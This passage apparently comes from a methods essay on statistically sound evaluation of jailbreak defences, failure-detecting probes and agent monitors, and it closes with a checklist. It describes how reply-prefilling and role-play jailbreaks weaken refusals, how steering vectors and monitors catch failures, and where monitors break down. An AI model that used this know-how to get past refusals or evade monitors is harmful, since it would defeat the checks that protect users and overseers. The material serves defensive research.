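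design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of cases in each cluster and ρ is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. With *m* = 25 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 200 requests provide about as much information as 59 independent ones. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends a statistical model that includes the clustering directly.

Another remedy is to resample whole clusters. Jin and colleagues calculated their margins of error by resampling tasks instead of individual runs, which keeps all the runs of a task together. The developer could do the same with requests or templates.

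Kaur gives a case where the unit of analysis affects what a safety result means. Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts drew a response from Claude 2 judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The 95% confidence interval for the rate per prompt is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not say how many of those were harmful, so the risk per response, which is closer to what users face, can't be calculated from the published figures.

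### When failures are rare

If a defence never fails in *n* independent attempts, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Kaur calculates that a defence that stops all 520 prompts in a popular set of harmful prompts could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, it would stop all 520 prompts 59% of the time. Two defences may therefore be equally good even if one never failed in testing and the other failed once.

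Comparing two failure rates takes more data than setting a bound on one. A researcher needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is 23%.

A test that finds no failures can still be good evidence. If the true failure rate were 1%, the 520 prompts would produce no failures only 0.5% of the time. If the rate were one in 10,000, this would happen 95% of the time, so ruling out a failure that rare takes either about 30,000 independent prompts or a different kind of evidence. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends looking for attacks that better separate safe models from unsafe ones instead of asking for larger sets of prompts.

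### Deciding before seeing the outcomes

A researcher who tests each of 32 layers for a difference, at a 5% false positive rate per test, has about an 81% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, so the real chance is lower, but the best of the 32 results will still tend to overstate the difference.

Holm's correction for multiple tests orders the *p*-values from smallest to largest. With three tests, the smallest must be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the last below 0.05, and testing stops at the first one that is not below its limit. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) named three tests in advance, applied this correction to them and described everything else as exploratory.

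Researchers also need to define the categories of failure before they know which repair worked on which failures. Otherwise, they can easily choose categories that make the match look natural. Jin and colleagues avoided this by labelling each failed run from its logs and making the label final before looking at the outcome of any repair. They also wrote down which repair should suit each label, then tried all the repairs on every failure.

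| Type of failure | Repair chosen in advance | Gain over the average of the other repairs, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge or ability | Stronger model | 64.5 (58.7 to 70.2) |
| Error while carrying out the task | Richer harness | 9.6 (4.8 to 13.9) |
| Wrong procedure | Skill | 3.8 (−5.7 to 14.5) |

The second row is the best evidence that the labels were useful. A stronger model repaired the most failures of every type, so the large gain in the first row is weak evidence that the researchers matched the repair to the failure correctly. They could label only 56.5% of the failures, and the rest may behave differently.

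The same design could help settle whether jailbreaks share a mechanism. A researcher would use activations to label each successful jailbreak as one that hides the harm in a request, one that strengthens the model's tendency to answer, or both. They would write down which steering vector should stop each kind, then test every vector on every jailbreak. If all the vectors worked equally well on all the jailbreaks, the labels would not help predict which vector stops which jailbreak.

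*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) shows a reasonable way to depart from a plan. It required at least 30 pairs of tasks in each category and planned to merge any category that fell short. Three did, with 15, 14 and 12 pairs. The paper states that the researchers chose the exact grouping after seeing these counts, so readers can judge how much that choice matters. It also draws no conclusions about the three original categories.

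### Holding out whole families

A probe that predicts failures may do well on new prompts only because they closely resemble its training prompts. The probes that Kirch and colleagues trained lost much of their accuracy on jailbreak methods absent from their training data. Repeated requests can also inflate a probe's score, because a random split puts the same request, in different disguises, in both the training and test sets.

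With 35 methods and 300 requests, as in their study, a researcher could hold out seven methods and 60 requests.

| | 240 familiar requests | 60 new requests |
|---|---|---|
| 28 familiar methods | 6,720 for training | 1,680 |
| 7 new methods | 1,680 | 420 |

The researcher should also set aside a few of the 6,720 prompts to measure accuracy on familiar material. The 420 prompts in the last cell are the strictest test. The two groups of 1,680 help explain a drop in accuracy, because only the requests are new in one and only the methods are new in the other. If the researcher tunes the probe after looking at any of these results, the final test needs a fresh set of prompts.

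Other parts of the test can matter as much as the method. Naagarajan and Streif tested monitors on agents that were serving simulated customers. They scored each monitor by how often it ranked a random failed run above a random completed one, where 50% is chance. When they changed the model that played the customer, the score of a monitor based on the text fell from 80.5% to 54.7%, while the score of one based on the agent's activations rose from 78.1% to 81.0%. The text monitor had apparently depended on the way the first simulator wrote.

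### Alarms that are mostly false

Researchers often train probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, which helps the probe learn but makes its accuracy misleading. Suppose a probe flags 80% of failures and correctly passes 80% of successes. On balanced data, 80% of the attempts it flags are failures. But in use, perhaps only 4% of jailbreak attempts get past the defence. The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts at that rate.

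| | Defence fails | Defence holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32 | 192 | 224 |
| No alarm | 8 | 768 | 776 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 224 alarms, about 14%, are right. The probe works as well as before, but there are now 24 successes for every failure, so wrongly flagging even a small share of them produces many false alarms. For half of the alarms to be right, the probe would have to pass about 97% of successes while still catching 80% of failures.

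If the probe outputs probabilities, the researcher can correct them by multiplying the odds by 4/96. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 on balanced data, which become 1 to 6, or 14%. The score must reach 96% before the corrected probability of failure is 50%.

Overall accuracy would not show any of this. The probe classifies 800 of the 1,000 attempts correctly, while a rule that never raises an alarm classifies 960 correctly. The probe is still useful, since checking the 224 attempts it flags would find 32 of the 40 failures. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such monitors to rank cases for people to review.

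### Can a simple guess do as well?

On the sets of failed runs that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step as the place where the agent went wrong was right 67% to 96% of the time, even though this rule ignores what the runs contain. A method for finding an agent's error may therefore seem impressive until it is compared with this rule.

This happened because of how the failed runs were labelled. In most of them, the agent had given up, so no single step had made the task impossible. The convention was to label the point where it gave up, usually near the end. Replaying the runs confirmed a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures. On those 66, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

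Naagarajan and Streif suggest a correction:

1. Score rules that always name the first, middle or last step, along with random guessing.
2. Choose the best of the three fixed rules on half of the runs, score it on the other half, and average over many such splits.
3. Report how far the method beats this rule, with a margin of error and a significance test.
4. Correct for the number of methods and data sets.

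Some published methods kept a clear lead after this correction, while others gained nothing on runs where the agent had given up. *Auditing Failure Attribution* found a similar problem in its own runs, where always naming the fourth turn was right in 42 of 163 cases (26%). In *CatchBench* (2026), two of the weaker language models scored below a rule that used only position, though the stronger ones beat every method that used only a run's structure.

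A better set of test cases can also make guessing harder. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) built a set in which the first mistake can come almost anywhere and some runs contain no mistake. But 541 of its 721 runs on computer-use tasks had failed, so always predicting failure would be correct for 75% of them.

Jailbreak studies need their own simple rules to compare predictors against. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026), a study of coding agents, compares a failure predictor with scores that ignore what the agent did, such as how often other models failed on the same issue. A predictor can rank a failed run on a hard issue above a completed run on an easy one based only on the difficulty of the issues. To check for this, the paper breaks the predictor's score down by pairs of failed and completed runs. A jailbreak study could likewise compare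 a probe with the average failure rates for the request and the jailbreak method, and with the length of the prompt.

### Intervening in both directions

A feature that passes these tests predicts failure but may not cause it. The next step is to test for causation by adding the feature to cases where the defence held and removing it from cases where the defence failed. Adding the feature can cause failure even if removing it doesn't prevent failure, and vice versa, as in the earlier example of a model with two harm signals.

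The controls matter as much as the direction. Kwon studied attacks in which the attacker starts the model's reply with words of agreement. Replacing the activations at the start of the reply with the average from harmful prompts restored refusal every time, but so did using the average from harmless prompts. The replacement was therefore only disrupting the attack, and Kwon dropped the claim that it had restored a signal of harm.

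Kwon tested a more specific change with the same kind of control. Kwon computed the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when the attack made it comply, using 260 prompts. Adding this difference early in the reply raised refusals on 100 other prompts from about 0% to 74%, while adding a random vector of the same length left them at 0%. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. The reverse test would subtract the same difference while the model responds to harmful requests without the attack, to see whether it starts to answer them.

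It also helps to test the change on a model that can't have the supposed mechanism. When Kwon stopped a Qwen model from attending to the attacker's opening words, refusal partly returned. The same change cut harmful content from 64% to 25% in a version with no safety training, which had no safety mechanism for those words to suppress. Most of the attack's power therefore seems to come from language models' ordinary tendency to continue what they have started.

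Agreement with labels cannot replace such tests. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) scored each method by how much of a run's loss of value occurred within one step of where the method located the failure. The method that agreed best with other judges ranked only fourth on this measure.

### Reporting what did not work

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have found an effect. When Kwon switched off each of 336 attention heads in turn, the refusal rate never changed. A software error could have produced the same result, so Kwon confirmed that switching off a head changed the model's scores for the next token. Switching off all the attention in the first layer did eliminate refusals, but the model was writing gibberish. Without reading the responses, Kwon could have mistaken the lack of refusals for a discovery.

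Null results also need margins of error. In Jin and colleagues' study, the margin of error for the effect of matching skills to procedural failures ran from a loss to a large gain, so the null result doesn't rule out a large benefit.

An average near zero can hide effects in opposite directions. One skill in the same study raised a model's score by 6.6 points on 53 mathematics questions and lowered it by 4.9 on the other 71. The skill had learned to pick an answer option that kept recurring in the data. Researchers should look for such splits, but they need to test a split on new questions if they found it only by searching.

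### Are matched cases too artificial?

A critic could object that attackers don't write matched pairs. Real jailbreaks vary in length, topic, language and persistence at once, and a defence may fail because of the combination. A role-play prompt and its padded counterpart might not resemble anything people would send.

Some evidence supports this concern. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, though, so this doesn't show that the test prompts differ from real attacks. Matching can also create oddities, for instance if a page of irrelevant padding confuses the model. Trying several kinds of padding would help reveal that.

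Researchers can add field cases once matched pairs have shown that role-play weakens a defence. The developer can then collect real failures and real successes from the same period and check whether role-play is more common among the failures. Field cases alone would not separate the effect of role-play from the effects of length and everything else that skilled attackers do. Matching helped in Billa's work on steering, where a relationship that was barely visible across mixed groups of concepts became clear in matched ones.

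This reply works only if someone adds the field cases. The 12.5-point difference in the invented experiment applies to those 200 requests and that padding, and the difference in real use could be much larger or smaller. If the field cases show no difference, role-play may be too rare in real attacks to matter, or the real prompts may contain something that cancels its effect. The developer could then build new matched pairs from the real prompts, changing one feature of each.

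### A checklist

Before collecting results:

- Write the question as "why this rather than that?" and name the unit of comparison.
- Plan to collect failures and successes from the same source, and to record how many of each there were.
- Use the same requests, number of attempts and settings on both sides, and compare methods at equal damage to general ability.
- Run a pilot to check that the test gives mixed outcomes.
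- Cross any factors that might change each other's effects.
- Calculate how many independent cases the comparison needs, allowing for clusters.
- Write down the main tests, the categories and the predicted result for each category.
- Set aside whole jailbreak methods and whole sets of requests for the final test.

After collecting them:

- Check the judge's errors separately for successes and failures.
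- Analyse matched cases as pairs, and resample by request or template.
- Compare every predictor with simple guesses, and recalculate its alarms at the failure rate expected in use.
- Add the suspected cause to successes and remove it from failures, with random changes and harmless prompts as controls.
- Read some of the full responses.
- Report every planned test with its margin of error, including the nulls, and explain any change of plan.
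- Look for the same difference in real cases.
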